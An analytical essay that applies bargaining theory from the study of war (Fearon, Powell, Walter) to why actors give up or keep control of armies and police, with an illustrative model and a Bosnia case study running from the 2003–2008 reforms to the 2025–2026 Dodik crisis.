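# When actors accept outside control over the forces that protect their autonomy

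## Why giving up a means of protection is hard

A protective capability is an instrument of power, such as an army, police force or weapon, that an actor holds partly so that others cannot dictate to it. The actor may be a state, a region within one or an armed movement. A capability is under external control when a body that its former owner cannot overrule alone has binding authority over it.

Proposals to put an actor's means of protection under outside control have a long history. The American states argued over their militias in the 1780s, France and its neighbours over a common European army in the 1950s, and Ukraine over the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had left on its soil. Actors sometimes accept such proposals, but more often they refuse. Frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, now raises the same question because some researchers have proposed that governments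 and companies share control of it. Most of the theory about why actors refuse comes from the study of war, particularly from work on why enemies so often fail to reach a settlement that would benefit both sides.

### Protective capabilities and ordinary assets

Losing a protective capability, unlike losing an ordinary asset, weakens the owner in future disputes. A yearly payment can compensate a region for the loss of a toll road. But if the region gives up its armed police in return for such a payment, it has a new worry, because it can no longer do much if the payments stop.

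Money settles many disputes over ordinary assets. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that princes before the age of nationalism often sold and partitioned land. He treats strategic land differently because ceding it affects later bargaining. If one side cedes the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria, it changes the odds in every later dispute, including any over whether the other side still owes it compensation for the Heights.

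The line between income and protection is blurred, though, because an asset that brings only income today can become a protective capability once it buys arms or once others cannot do without it. Territory may matter because it holds a mountain pass or because its taxes pay for soldiers. Oil is income to the seller, but Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait as an effort to stop Iraq from gaining leverage over countries that depend on oil.

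### Degrees of external control

External control comes in degrees. Two ideas help to separate them: custody, which is physical possession of a capability, and operational control, which is the power to order and carry out its use. From the lightest degree to the heaviest:

1. Inspection. Outsiders have a right to look. The owner keeps custody and operational control, and loses some secrecy.
2. A shared veto. The owner keeps custody but needs somebody else's consent before it uses the capability. The outside body can stop a use and cannot order one.
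3. Wartime command only. The owner recruits, pays, trains and employs the force in ordinary times, and an outside commander takes over operational control when war comes.
4. Full command. The outside body gives the orders in peacetime too, although the soldiers may still live among the former owner's people.
5. Transfer or destruction. The former owner has neither custody nor operational control.

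This order follows the outside body's increasing power, but that power and the owner's discomfort don't necessarily rise together. A veto over police operations can cause friction daily, while a region could live for decades under an arrangement for wartime command and hardly notice it.

The degree of control given up on paper can also differ from the degree given up in practice, since an owner that kept custody can often take back operational control by ignoring the agreement. The reversibility of a step, meaning how quickly and easily the actor could rebuild or take back what it gave up, therefore matters about as much as the step's formal rank. Soldiers who still live in their home region can walk home with their rifles, but a dismantled warhead is much harder to get back. Consolidation, which brings separately held capabilities under one authority, may pass through several of these degrees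 and can stall at any of them.

### The commitment problem

Fearon starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful. Suppose two parties dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning all of it by force, and fighting costs each of them $20. Each can expect to gain $30 by fighting, so any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off. More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of the prize. If neither side likes or dislikes gambling, both prefer a peaceful settlement to war when A's share is between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Fearon calls this the bargaining range.

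By this reasoning, an actor should also be able to trade away its army, saving the upkeep and receiving a settlement at least as good as it could have fought for. Fearon offers two main reasons why such bargains fail even between clear-headed parties. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

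He works this out for a rising side A and a declining side B. A would win a war today with probability *p*₁ and, from tomorrow on, with a higher probability *p*₂. In each period A makes a demand, and B gives in or fights. Tomorrow A will demand as much as its new strength allows, and both sides know this today. The best that A can do for B in the meantime is to leave it the entire prize for one period. That may not be enough. B prefers to fight today whenever

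δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B(1 − δ)²

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the parties give to the next period compared with the present one. Roughly, B fights if its coming loss of power is large compared with its costs of war. An actor that is thinking of handing over its army stands where B stands, except that it would bring the decline on itself. It has the simpler option of keeping the army.

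In this model, B may fight to avoid the peace it would have to live with once A is stronger, even if it does not expect anyone to attack it later. Each side understands the other's motives perfectly, so B has not misread A. Verification, or checking that another party has kept its promise, therefore does not solve the problem unless someone can also act on a breach. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Its leaders might have liked to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans, to remove a reason for Austria and Germany to strike early. He argues that even if monitoring had been easy, the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could push harder and Austria would have to put up with it.

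The problem is worse when what is being bargained over is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, in large part because it could not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit himself to demanding no more may have led or contributed to a war that both sides wished to avoid, and one case does not seem enough to support a much stronger claim.

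Repeated dealings, the usual remedy for mistrust, may not help here. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the other side does, works only if the cheated party survives to retaliate.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that Fearon's commitment problems all arise from a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. To keep the stronger side from fighting, the weaker side must promise it a stream of future benefits. But once the weaker side has become strong, it will no longer want to provide them, so the amount it can credibly promise is limited. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received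 what it could secure by force.

In the simplest version of the model, fighting destroys a fraction *f* of the prize, and the rising side's chance of victory is about to grow by Δ. If the parties are patient, the declining side fights when Δ(1 − *f*) > *f*. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, for example, the declining side fights when Δ is more than 0.25. When the shift is slower, the two sides can still reach a deal. Disbanding an army in one season is among the most abrupt shifts of power in politics.

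The same logic can give a strong actor a reason to accept limits. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some source of its new strength, since this removes its rival's reason to attack early. He reads the old European custom of "compensation" this way. Under that custom, a state that had won territory was expected to let the other powers make gains too. This works only where the parties can reliably transfer the sources of power, which is easier with provinces than with know-how.

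### Disarmament and guarantors

Fearon and Powell wrote mostly about states that keep their armies after signing an agreement. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied parties to civil wars, who cannot. From 1940 to 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. Stubbornness did not seem to explain the gap, because seventeen of the forty-one civil wars she studied reached formal peace talks, and nearly all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire, though many then collapsed.

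Walter argues that two states can make peace, withdraw behind their borders and stay armed, so if one cheats, the other is roughly where it was before the treaty. The parties to a civil war, by contrast, have to share one country, and eventually that means one army. Once they have disarmed, they can neither enforce the terms they agreed to nor survive an attack, and each knows that the other knows this. Both may therefore refuse to sign, or stop complying at the first small violation, even when they have settled every underlying issue and sincerely want peace. *Containing Fear* (Lake and Rothchild, 1996) lists the same inability of one group to reassure another among the main sources of ethnic conflict.

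Walter argues that new shared institutions offer little reassurance at this stage. People with no experience of sharing power often design them, and former government and rebel officials staff them. These institutions might eventually protect everybody, but in their first year they could just as well become tools of repression.

A third party can help by acting as a guarantor, promising to protect the side that has given up its capability. Sudan's Anya Nya rebels would not sign the Addis Ababa agreement until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety. The UNITA rebels in Angola would not begin to demobilise before a United Nations force of 12,000 was in place. But the guarantor's promise must also be believable. According to Walter, the guarantor needs its own interest in keeping its word, such as investments or an alliance, as well as enough force to punish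 whichever side cheats and the will to use it. It should also show its resolve in advance, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would draw them in.

These conditions are in tension, because a neighbour with strong interests and a large army is a credible protector but is also well placed to become the next party that dictates terms. Syria in Lebanon is one of Walter's examples of a sufficiently powerful guarantor, and she writes that Syria "could occupy" the country. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* takes up Walter's argument and questions whether civil wars need forceful guarantees to end.

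### An illustrative model of acceptance

A small model can illustrate how these considerations compare. The numbers below are invented, and nobody has measured the model's quantities for a real army.

Let everything in dispute be worth 1. An actor would win a conflict with probability *p* if it keeps its capability, and with a lower probability *p′* if it gives the capability up. Conflict would lower the actor's payoff by *c*, and losing the everyday use of the capability would lower it by *d*. In exchange for the capability, the other side promises the actor a share *x*. Pooling also brings a benefit *b*, such as lower military spending or a reward from outside. The actor puts the probability that the other side will keep its promise at *q*.

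If it refuses, it can fall back on a conflict with its capability intact, which is worth *p* − *c*. If it accepts and the other side keeps the promise, it gets *x*. If the other side breaks the promise, the actor must fight in its weakened state and is left with *p′* − *c*. It collects *b* and suffers *d* in either event. Accepting is therefore worth

*qx* + (1 − *q*)(*p′* − *c*) + *b* − *d*

and the actor accepts if this is at least *p* − *c*. Moving the terms that contain *q* to one side gives

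*q*(*x* − *p′* + *c*) ≥ *p* − *p′* − *b* + *d*

The cost of conflict has dropped out on the right, because the actor would pay it both when it refuses and when the other side cheats. Dividing through, which is allowed as long as a kept promise beats a broken one, gives the condition for acceptance:

*q* ≥ (*p* − *p′* − *b* + *d*) / (*x* − *p′* + *c*)

The numerator is the fighting power the actor puts at risk, minus what it gains from pooling, plus what it loses in daily use. The denominator is the difference between a kept promise and a broken one.

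For example, an evenly matched actor has *p* = 0.5, and giving up its capability would cut its chances to *p′* = 0.1. It would lose *c* = 0.1 in a conflict, the other side promises it *x* = 0.5, and it would gain *b* = 0.05 from pooling. If it has no day-to-day use for the capability (*d* = 0), it needs *q* to be at least 0.35/0.5, or 0.70. If *d* is 0.15, it needs *q* to be 0.5/0.5, or certainty.

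| What the actor gives up | *p′* | *b* | *d* | Lowest *q* it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole capability, no everyday use | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The whole capability, in everyday use | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| The whole capability, with a guarantor's troops present | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A first step that lowers its odds a little | 0.4 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.44 |
| A first step that turns out to be decisive | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.78 |

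The term *d* comes from a contrast in Bosnia, whose leaders accepted a single army but not a single police force. Unlike an army, a police force is in use every day. If *d* is above 0.15 and the other numbers are unchanged, no degree of trust is enough, because even a perfectly kept promise is worth less than the fallback. An actor may therefore refuse a well-guaranteed offer even if it fully trusts the guarantee, and only a larger share or a larger benefit can change its decision. Outsiders sometimes supply the benefit through conditionality, which makes a reward such as alliance membership depend on the reform.

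Where the obstacle is fear, a guarantor can raise *q* by making the other side worse off if it cheats. It can also raise *p′* by stationing troops nearby, so that the actor is less helpless if the other side cheats anyway. Raising *p′* from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the trust the actor needs from 0.70 to 0.50. High reversibility has a similar effect, because an actor that could rearm within weeks never loses much of its ability to protect itself.

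The benefit *b* can be larger than it looks, because keeping a capability is expensive. Powell observes that much formal work on war treats weapons as free, and he quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Eisenhower was weighing a preventive attack, but the same expense can also be a reason to pool capabilities.

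The model makes acceptance look easier than it usually is, because it assumes that an actor that refuses ends up in a conflict. Many actors can refuse and carry on as before. If carrying on is worth 0.5 to the actor, as much as the other side promises, the *q* it needs with *d* = 0 rises from 0.70 to 0.90. On this view, an actor that is at peace and comfortable is unlikely to give up its army unless the benefit of pooling is large.

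### Why small steps stop helping

An actor facing a frightening bargain has an obvious option, which is to divide it into smaller steps. In the model this works well at first. A step that lowers *p* only to 0.4 and brings a quarter of the benefit requires a *q* of 0.0875/0.2, or about 0.44. The actor can take that step with a partner it would never trust with the whole bargain, and see what happens.

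Theory supports the method as long as small transfers change the odds of winning a war only slightly. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength, and under this condition they never fight. The stronger party makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the weaker party is no better off fighting, and the weaker party gives way each time. If the odds jump at some point, because the next strip of land contains a mountain pass or a river line, the weaker party may fight rather than give up that strip. In Fearon's version, any jump leads to war if the parties are patient enough. Powell considers this result too fragile. When fighting destroys a lasting fraction *f* of the prize, the jump has to reach at least *f*/(1 − *f*) before war is certain, which is again 0.25 if a fifth of the prize is lost.

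Walter reaches a similar conclusion by looking at disarmament. Groups can delay disarming, do it gradually and match each other unit for unit, but at some point each can no longer defend itself alone. An opponent who plans to cheat can wait until then. She argues that even a plan that is 95 percent free of risk may be unacceptable if the remaining 5 percent is annihilation.

In the model, a gradual plan works badly when one step is decisive. Suppose the first quarter of the hardware includes the one decisive part, so that *p* falls at once from 0.5 to 0.1 while only a quarter of the benefit arrives. The actor then needs a *q* of 0.3875/0.5, or about 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the whole exchange, because it takes on the full danger for a quarter of the benefit.

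Putting the decisive step last does not remove the difficulty, because good conduct in the early steps is weak evidence about the last one. A partner that plans to cheat later can keep its small promises too. The early steps also weaken the actor. After a harmless first step, its chance of prevailing has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, and its fallback from 0.4 to 0.3. If the other side still offers a share of 0.5, the remaining step requires a *q* of only about 0.53. The requirement is this low because the actor has less left to lose, not because it is safer. An actor that looks ahead will count this against the first step, and may refuse something that looks trivial to outsiders, as Finland did with its islands.

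Gradual consolidation suits capabilities whose power grows roughly in proportion to their size, such as infantry battalions, but not those in which the rest depends on a single part. It suits more capabilities when steps are easy to reverse, because a step that the actor can undo in time keeps *p′* close to *p*.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the actor as one person with one set of interests. Fearon deliberately makes the same assumption, setting aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others bear its costs. Powell partly relaxes it. In one of his models, a faction in power can accept a settlement or fight, and winning a war makes it more likely to stay in office. The faction may choose war even though the country as a whole would do better from the settlement, because it prefers a large share of a smaller prize to a small share of the full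 one, and its domestic rivals cannot credibly promise to make up the difference. The temptation grows with the value of holding office. The same argument applies outside war. A party leader whose influence rests on appointing police chiefs could turn down a merger that would benefit nearly every voter, and a *d* calculated for the region would not show why.

Identity is harder to fit in, because people may see an army or a holy place as something that cannot be shared or exchanged at all. Powell replies that no object is indivisible in the relevant sense, since the parties could draw lots for it with the same odds as war and none of the destruction. He argues that the real obstacle is holding the loser to the result. This is logically sound but less convincing as a description of how people treat such things. Fearon gives a good counterexample in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led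 to the Franco-Prussian war. Two princes could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but this would have broken so many conventions that nobody could have won support for it at home. Goddard, whom Powell cites, argues that whether territory seems indivisible depends on how leaders justify their claims to it while they bargain. If that also holds for armies and police forces, *d* depends partly on the negotiation itself, and a leader who wants to refuse can increase it by giving speeches.

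Finally, the actor in the model is free to refuse, but some actors give up their arms because they have lost a war or face an ultimatum. A threat like this makes refusal worse without making the promise more reliable. If the cost of conflict rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the *q* that the actor needs drops from 0.70 to 0.50, and it may sign while expecting the other side to cheat half the time. Acceptance under such pressure is therefore poor evidence that the actor trusted the terms.

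## Bosnia: one army accepted, one police force refused

Between 2003 and 2007 foreign officials pressed the Bosnian Serb leadership to give up its army and its police. The leaders gave up the army but kept the police. Many of the same people dealt with both demands, so the two cases are closer to a controlled comparison than most in history. Kikic (2007), in *Defence Reform and Police Reform Processes in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, compared the reforms using interviews she held in Sarajevo in May 2007. Her interviewees worked for NATO, the EU and other international bodies, so her account is better evidence of what outsiders thought than of what motivated Bosnian Serb politicians.

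### The Dayton settlement

The war in Bosnia and Herzegovina began in 1992 and ended with the Dayton Agreement, negotiated in Ohio in November 1995 and signed in Paris that December. The agreement kept Bosnia as one state but divided it into two largely self-governing "entities". The Republika Srpska has a large Serb majority. The Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina is mostly Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) and Croat, and consists of ten cantons with wide powers of their own. After the small Brčko District became self-governing in 1999, this country of about four million people had fourteen constitutions and fourteen governments. The state constitution, which is part of the Dayton Agreement, leaves to the entities every power that it does not expressly give to the state.

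A foreign official, the High Representative, oversees the civilian side of the settlement on behalf of a council of 55 countries and agencies. At a meeting in Bonn in December 1997, the council gave the High Representative the power to impose laws at any level of government and to dismiss any official, elected or not. The High Representative may change any law except the Dayton constitution. Bosnian politicians therefore negotiated over their army and police with an official who could remove them from office.

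### Defence reform

The constitution did not mention defence, and each entity claimed authority over it. The Republika Srpska had its own army, and the Federation had another, which was in practice separate Bosniak and Croat armies. The state commanded neither entity's army, and each regarded the other as a threat.

A scandal gave outsiders an opportunity to push for defence reform. In August 2002 it emerged that Orao, an aircraft institute under the Republika Srpska's general staff and defence ministry, had taken part in transferring arms to Iraq in breach of a United Nations embargo. Bosnian politicians had meanwhile committed to joining the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of cooperation with countries outside the alliance. In May 2003 the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, set up a Defence Reform Commission to draft the laws required for membership. James Locher, an American,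 chaired it, and the defence ministers of both entities were members.

The commission's first proposals were modest. *The Path to Partnership for Peace* (2003) proposed that Bosnia's Presidency, which has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member, should command the armed forces collectively with the help of a new state defence ministry. Operational control would move to the state, but the entities would keep their armies, weapons and defence ministries, and would still recruit, train and equip soldiers. An entity's president could still order out units for limited use after a natural disaster or a serious accident. The commission also wanted to cut professional soldiers from 19,090 to 12,000 and reservists from 240,000 to 60,000. The state parliament passed the defence law in December 2003.

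That law required the Presidency to decide by consensus, so the Serb member could block any use of the army, including against the Republika Srpska. This reassured the Serbs without making them rely on anyone's promise, at least as long as soldiers obeyed the law.

One member of the commission told Kikic that everybody involved understood that the entity ministries would have to close before Bosnia could join NATO. The commission left this out of its 2003 report because the deadline was short and the state did not yet have a budget to pay an army. So the Bosnian Serb leaders took a small step while knowing roughly where it led, even though an actor that looks ahead has reason to refuse such a step.

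The next step came under much heavier pressure. In June and December 2004, NATO declined to invite Bosnia into the partnership, mainly because the Republika Srpska was not helping the war crimes tribunal in The Hague to catch its fugitives. *Bosnia's Stalled Police Reform* (2005), by the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, reports that Ratko Mladić, whom the tribunal had indicted over the Srebrenica massacre, stayed on the payroll of the Republika Srpska's army until February 2002. He had hidden in one of the army's compounds, at Han Pijesak, as recently as July 2004.

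On 16 December 2004, Ashdown's office, the EU's military force and the American embassy jointly announced penalties. Ashdown removed nine people from public positions and froze six bank accounts. (Kikic counts 69 dismissals, which probably includes those Ashdown had made in June.) The United States froze the assets of the Serbian Democratic Party (SDS), which governed the Republika Srpska, and barred its leaders from entry. Ashdown also brought forward the closure of the entity defence ministries from 2008 to the end of 2005. According to Kikic, he used his special powers to do this, but the International Crisis Group says he only demanded it.

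On 30 August 2005 the Republika Srpska's assembly voted to give up the entity's army and defence ministry. The single army was formed on 1 January 2006, and conscription ended that day. By late 2007 it had fewer than 10,000 professional soldiers and 5,000 reservists, according to *The worst in class* (2007) by the European Stability Initiative (ESI), a think tank. At the end of the war, three armies had an estimated 419,000 soldiers. NATO invited Bosnia into the Partnership for Peace in November 2006, after refusing twice. Mladić was still free, so the allies had by then relaxed the condition behind their earlier refusals.

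Parts of the wartime armies survived the merger. Three infantry regiments, one each for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, carry on those armies' traditions and have their own insignia, but no operational command. Each regiment supplies one battalion to each of the army's three infantry brigades. An infantryman therefore serves mostly among people from his own group, in a brigade that contains all three. Each group also kept its seat in the Presidency and a share of the senior posts in the defence ministry. The Republika Srpska also held on to some military land and buildings, and in 2007 its officials were still obstructing the transfer of such property to the state.

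This arrangement seems easier to reverse than one would expect of a "single army", because battalions drawn from one group could in principle split off whole. But an entity that wanted its army back would have to rebuild the ministry, general staff and budget that once ran it.

### Police reform

The police had been a main instrument of ethnic cleansing during the war. A United Nations mission then cut their numbers by about half and began to remove officers who had taken part in wartime crimes, but it did not change how the police were organized. In the mid-2000s the Republika Srpska, the Federation, the ten cantons and Brčko each had a police force, and officers from one entity could not pursue a suspect into the other. The International Crisis Group reported that the Republika Srpska's police had not arrested any of the tribunal's fugitives.

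In November 2003 the European Commission listed police reform among sixteen areas in which Bosnia had to make progress before it could negotiate a Stabilisation and Association Agreement, an early formal step towards EU membership. The Commission then paid for a review of the police, which came out on 30 June 2004. The reviewers did not think that having fifteen law enforcement agencies, including two at state level, was a weakness in itself. The Netherlands had twenty-five regional forces as well as a national one, and Switzerland had twenty-six cantonal forces. They considered three models workable in Bosnia:

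- a single national police force;
- one force for each entity and none for the cantons, alongside Brčko's police and the state agencies;
- a system built up from the cantons and the Republika Srpska's police regions, with shared services such as training and information technology.

Days later Ashdown set up a Police Restructuring Commission and told it to propose "a single structure of policing" under a state ministry. Wilfried Martens, a former prime minister of Belgium, chaired it. The commission did not vote. Martens was to decide when its members had reached enough of a consensus, but they never did. The members from the Republika Srpska offered only limited state supervision of the existing forces. Martens published the report on his own authority, with alternative maps that divided the country into five, ten or eleven police areas. Each map included areas that crossed the boundary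 between the entities. In January 2005 Ashdown chose the map with ten areas.

The EU backed the plan with three principles:

1. The state alone makes laws for the police and sets their budget.
2. Politicians do not interfere in police operations.
3. Technical policing needs determine the boundaries of local police areas.

The third principle did not mention the line between the entities. But when talks collapsed in May 2005, the Office of the High Representative (OHR) issued a statement, *Failure of Police Reform*, that interpreted the principles to mean that police areas must cross the line wherever necessary.

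In talks on Mount Vlašić that April, the other parties made large concessions. The entities would have had seats on a state police board and on local oversight councils, and the director of local police would have had two deputies to help coordinate with the entities. The International Crisis Group, which wanted the merger, thought these concessions would leave the entities in control of policing, but the Republika Srpska refused them. On 30 May its assembly rejected any model in which local police areas crossed the boundary, and in July its main parties did not attend the next round of talks.

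By October 2005 the whole EU agreement was at risk, and the leaders of the main parties, including the Bosnian Serb ones, accepted the three principles. This was enough for the EU to open negotiations. But the leaders had agreed on very little, because they left the design to a new directorate, and the Republika Srpska's representatives attended its meetings only as observers. The directorate's report of December 2006 dropped the demand that police areas cross the boundary but still placed all police under state command and a single budget. The state government did not approve it by the March 2007 deadline. By then the two politicians who mattered most were Haris Silajdžić, the Bosniak member of the Presidency, who wanted to abolish the Republika Srpska's police, and Milorad Dodik, who had become the Republika Srpska's prime minister in 2006 and insisted on keeping them.

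A new High Representative, Miroslav Lajčák, tried again in August 2007. When the parties missed his deadline, he imposed changes to the law on the state government and threatened further measures. The state's prime minister, a Serb ally of Dodik, resigned on 1 November. Within weeks the party leaders compromised and again promised a police reform in line with the EU's principles. The EU initialled its agreement with Bosnia in December. In April 2008 the state parliament passed two police laws, which set up a directorate to coordinate the police and several agencies for work such as forensics and training. The laws left the entity and cantonal forces in place and postponed the rest of the reform until Bosnia reformed its constitution, which it has not done. The EU signed the agreement in June 2008.

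### Everyday power

The simplest explanation is that the police matter more to anyone who governs. An army is a means of control mainly in wartime, but the police arrest people every day. A senior official in the High Representative's office told Kikic that the police can also arrest the politicians negotiating over police reform. The International Crisis Group described policing as one of the SDS's main levers of power, and the party's friends among the fugitives had good reason to care which police were looking for them. In the previous section's model, giving up the police means incurring *d*, the loss of everyday use, which no guarantee can make up for.

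The army still mattered to the Bosnian Serb leaders. Vetschera and Damian, whom Kikic cites, argued that the leaders resisted early defence reform because command over an army was the last symbol of their claim to statehood, not because they feared an attack. If that is right, the police force they kept was of more practical use to them than the army they gave up.

Better evidence for the everyday-use argument comes from the police agencies that Bosnia created at state level. The Republika Srpska tolerated a State Border Service and the State Investigation and Protection Agency (SIPA), which deals with organised crime and other serious offences. By 2007 the two had more than 3,200 officers, almost a fifth of the country's police. They took over certain tasks but left the Republika Srpska's own force in charge of ordinary policing. The Republika Srpska therefore objected to losing its own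 police, not to state police as such. Northern Ireland also fits the argument, because armed groups there gave up their weapons before the parties settled the question of policing.

### What NATO and the EU offered

Kikic puts more weight on the outsiders. The United States led the defence reform, together with NATO and the High Representative. Many Bosnians credited the Americans with ending the war, and the Americans supplied the chairmen, money and constant attention. The EU led the police reform, and many Bosnians remembered how little it had achieved during the war. It also kept funding police programmes in Bosnia while some of the parties that benefited from them blocked the reform. Some of her interviewees thought that NATO's partnership was a stronger incentive than the EU's agreement.

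EU membership would have been worth far more to most Bosnians than a NATO cooperation programme, and the High Representative's office cited polls in which most people in the Republika Srpska wanted to join the EU. But membership was distant, and its benefits would have gone to citizens in general, while the politicians who controlled the police would have lost that control. Dodik said Bosnia had never been in the EU, "so what is the problem to wait another five or six ...". He also predicted that by the time membership came near, a new European Commission would not care about the police, and he proved broadly right sooner than he expected.

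The threats behind the two reforms differed more clearly than the rewards. Alongside the penalties of December 2004, High Representative Ashdown's office "demanded" faster defence reform but only "expected" the Republika Srpska to accept the police proposals. The defence commission had found a legal basis for its plans in the existing constitution, but the police commission proposed an amendment, which required a two-thirds majority in the lower house of the state parliament. Ashdown said publicly in May 2005 that he could not impose police reform, partly because it was beyond his powers and partly because the EU wanted Bosnia's own politicians to adopt it. Bosnian Serb leaders who resisted police reform therefore knew that he had ruled out the most obvious way of overriding them.

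### Whether the demand made sense

ESI argues that outsiders asked for the wrong thing. It could find no other country in the region from which the EU had demanded a centralised police force. Macedonia signed an agreement with the EU when it was close to civil war, and the settlement there let elected local officials choose local police chiefs. The union of Serbia and Montenegro had no central police when it began its negotiations. ESI also found little evidence of an emergency. In 2004 Bosnia had 2.02 murders per 100,000 people, compared with 2.75 in Sweden, and Bosnian police had identified the perpetrators in more than nine out of ten cases.

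Merging the police forces would not have saved money either. ESI quoted a 2005 estimate by the International Monetary Fund that the police wage bill would rise permanently by a third, from 1.8 to 2.4 percent of GDP, because the state paid better than the entities did. When customs officers from the Republika Srpska became state employees, their pay had gone up by about 160 percent for the same work. Defence reform, by contrast, cut tens of thousands of posts from armies that the country could not afford.

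The International Crisis Group's evidence supports the opposite view. It calculated that policing took close to 10 percent of government budgets, double the share in the EU, and that recorded crime rose by 22 percent in the Republika Srpska and 32 percent in the Federation in 2004. ESI's figures show a 7 percent fall between 2005 and 2006, so both sets of figures may be correct for the years they cover. A person close to the talks also told the Crisis Group that everybody on the police commission except the Republika Srpska's interior minister privately thought the proposed system would work better.

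ESI makes a good case that the EU could have asked for less, but this does not show that a better argument would have persuaded the Republika Srpska to accept the plan. If even its own police professionals saw merit in the plan, its politicians were refusing for other reasons. They would very likely have accepted a lighter demand, since the second of the reviewers' models would have kept the Republika Srpska's police force whole. But that model would also have left in place the control that outsiders were trying to remove.

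### Leaders and events

Kikic's interviewees often talked about personalities. They praised Locher's ability to bring people together and thought Martens had little control over his commission. Events also mattered. The Orao and Han Pijesak affairs embarrassed the army just when outsiders wanted to reform it. In June 2006 the countries that supervise the High Representative announced that the office would close within a year, and many officials believed this had emboldened the Republika Srpska.

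The Republika Srpska's assembly rejected cross-boundary policing on 30 May 2005, and the same assembly voted to give up the army on 30 August, with the SDS in government and Ashdown in office throughout. Dodik's return to power and the announcement about the High Representative's office both came later, so they can help explain only why the refusal lasted, not why the assembly originally treated the army and the police differently. The fugitives don't explain that difference either, because the police had been at least as ineffective as the army at catching them.

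Kikic also argues that the defence reformers moved step by step while the police reformers asked for everything at once, and that local politicians felt more ownership of the defence reform. The approaches did differ, but by December 2006 the police plan had shrunk considerably and the Republika Srpska still refused it. Ownership seems to describe the outcome more than explain it. Delegates could speak for their leaders on defence because their leaders were willing to agree.

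What the pair cannot do is separate differences that always came together:

| | Army | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Use in peacetime | Rare | Daily |
| Opening demand | Shared command over armies that the entities kept | An end to the entities' own forces |
| Bosnian Serb veto over use | Yes, in the Presidency | None in the commission's plan |
| Change to the Dayton constitution | Not needed, according to the defence commission | Proposed by the police commission |
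| Effect on public spending | Lower | Higher, at least on the IMF's estimate |
| Leading outsiders | United States and NATO | EU |

The effect of the veto is the hardest to separate from that of everyday use. Because the Serb member could block any order, giving up the army barely increased the danger to the Republika Srpska, and its leaders might have accepted for that reason even if they had used the army every day. The talks on Mount Vlašić came closest to a test, since they offered the entities a good deal of influence over a merged police force, and the Republika Srpska refused. But that influence came through seats on a board, without a veto. A veto would also be much less practical for police work, because police could make few arrests if three politicians had to agree to each one. To some extent, then, the police plan lacked a veto because police are used every day, so the lack of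 a veto is not an entirely separate explanation for the refusal.

### The crisis of 2025 and 2026

Twenty years later the Republika Srpska's leaders needed the police they had kept. In February 2025 the state court convicted Dodik, by then the entity's president, of defying the High Representative. It sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years. The next day the Republika Srpska's assembly passed laws to stop the state's police and judiciary from operating on its territory (European Council on Foreign Relations, *A dangerous gamble*, 2025). Bosnia's Constitutional Court later struck down the laws.

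The state's police agency, SIPA, fared badly. On 11 March its director, Darko Ćulum, an ally of Dodik, announced that he was resigning to return to the Republika Srpska's interior ministry. A day later the authorities issued warrants for Dodik and for the entity's prime minister and speaker, according to TRT World's *Bosnia issues arrest warrant for defiant Republika Srpska president*. In April SIPA officers went to East Sarajevo to arrest Dodik, but armed police from the Republika Srpska stopped them. This clearly showed how useful the entity's police were to him, though they could not protect him from everything. Dodik later went to the court voluntarily, and it converted his prison term into a fine. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) records that the state's election commission took away his presidency in August 2025.

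There is less evidence on the army, but it is more reassuring. The laws of February 2025 targeted the state's police and courts, not its soldiers. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), which covers the six months to April 2026, describes security as stable but fragile and the disputes as still confined to politics. But the army's absence from the crisis is weak evidence of its unity, because the consensus rule that had made the merger acceptable also kept the army out. Under that rule, nobody could lawfully send the army against the Republika Srpska without the agreement of the Serb member of the Presidency, Željka Cvijanović, who belongs to Dodik's party. Outside troops provided some of the reassurance instead. TRT World's *Is Milorad Dodik pushing Bosnia towards another conflict?* reported that the EU reinforced its peacekeepers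 in March 2025, and Swissinfo's *Alto representante internacional advierte a la ONU contra secesionismo serbobosnio* reported that it still had about 1,500 soldiers in Bosnia in October 2026.

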